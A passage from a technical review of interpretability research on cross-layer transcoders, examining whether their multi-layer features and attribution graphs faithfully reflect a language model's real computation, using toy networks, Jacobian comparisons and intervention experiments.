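Counting a cross-layer transcoder's features doesn't help either. Shi and colleagues report that when Bushnaq and colleagues compared methods on their 67-million-parameter model, the number of transcoder features in use grew with dictionary size, for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The number of weight pieces in use, however, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers varied the available number eightfold. Weight pieces are therefore a more stable unit for counting, but each one belongs to a single matrix, so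 researchers would have to group pieces to find a computation that spans layers.

### How much features write to later layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) measured how much CLT features use their connections to later layers in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. For each feature, they squared the lengths of its decoder directions and calculated what share of the total came from layers after the one the feature reads from. A feature that reads at layer 10 and writes directions of length 1, 1 and 2 to layers 10, 11 and 12 has a share of (1 + 4) / (1 + 1 + 4), or about 0.83.

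In two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, most features had a share above 0.8 across the four layers examined in each. In late layers, a separate group had shares of around 0.5 and closely matched individual MLP neurons. At every layer tested, the more a feature resembled a neuron, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

A feature at the thirteenth of Gemma's 26 layers can write to its own layer and 13 later ones. If it wrote equally to all 14, its share would be 13/14, or 0.93, so a share above 0.8 is not especially striking. Features with a share of 0.5 are unusual because they concentrate their writing on their own layer.

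Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model, based partly on a test that compared the Jacobians of ordinary transcoders and the MLP. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The similarity was about 0.3 both for all features together and for the neuron-like features alone, but only about 0.05 for the others. If the same holds for cross-layer transcoders, the features that write most to later layers least resemble the MLP's real computation.

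But they did not run the Jacobian test on the CLTs. Joint computation would also predict the correlation, because a feature that neurons in several layers compute together shouldn't match any one of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary, and it is consistent with both a real cross-layer feature and an artifact of the CLT.

### A path the network does not take

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can predict every MLP output correctly and still misrepresent how the network computed it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows this in a toy network whose computation the researchers chose.

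The network must compute whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer computes the result for each pair. Its second layer takes those two results as input, so it must run after the first, and it activates only if both conditions hold.

The CLT learned a different method. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Other first-layer features handled the remaining inputs. No second-layer feature was ever active, yet the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly. Blocking the first layer's output from reaching the second stops the network from computing the answer, so the second layer depends on the first. Anyone reading the CLT would wrongly conclude that the two layers worked in parallel.

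The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The CLTs in *Circuit Tracing* use the penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ zᵢ)

where Dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder directions into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. For small values, tanh is nearly proportional to its input, so a feature that writes to two layers gets the discount that the original crosscoder avoided. For large values, tanh levels off at 1, and the feature costs only half as much as two single-layer features. The discount helps when two layers really compute one feature, but it also rewards the CLT for merging two steps into one.

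The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so they are easy to memorise. A language model has far too many for a CLT to replace all of the model's intermediate steps with a list of cases, but a CLT could still do this for common phrases. In one example, Gemma 2 2B recites a software licence and has to predict "sell" in a list of verbs. Per-layer transcoders found general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for forms of "sell". The CLT's features were mostly connected straight to the first two layers, as if the model had only memorised the phrase. When the researchers suppressed the verb-list features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same features had a similar effect in a made-up licence. This is good evidence that the CLT graph left out something the model uses, though only for one behaviour.

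When the two kinds of transcoder disagree, either the CLT or the single-layer transcoder may be wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that a single-layer transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the original layer doesn't use. The original layer computed the absolute value of each input number separately. One input, with ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a single feature for that whole input, because one active feature is sparser than three.

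Olah removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian. The two Jacobians had differed on the repeated input because this invented feature made each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. An exact match may not be desirable in a real model, since superposition adds small unwanted effects to the Jacobian. Olah also noted that having to predict the model's state after every step limits how far a transcoder's mechanisms can differ from the model's. A CLT is less constrained, because a feature can predict outputs many layers after the point where it reads.

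Interventions on the original model provide a more direct check. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the 18-layer model and measured the effects on other features. The graphs' estimates of influence between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. They also made the same changes in the original model and in a replacement model built from CLT features. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries made the direction of the effects slightly less accurate and their size much less accurate, possibly because the replacement model did not readjust the original model's normalisation after a change.

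These results support using CLT graphs as rough guides to which features matter, especially over short distances. They give weaker support to the claim that a feature writing to ten layers describes one computation shared by those layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists how the fidelity of CLTs scales in large models as an open question. Nobody appears to have tested the multi-layer features of a language model's CLT by blocking the later layers from reading what the earlier ones wrote, the intervention that exposed the false parallel path in the toy network.
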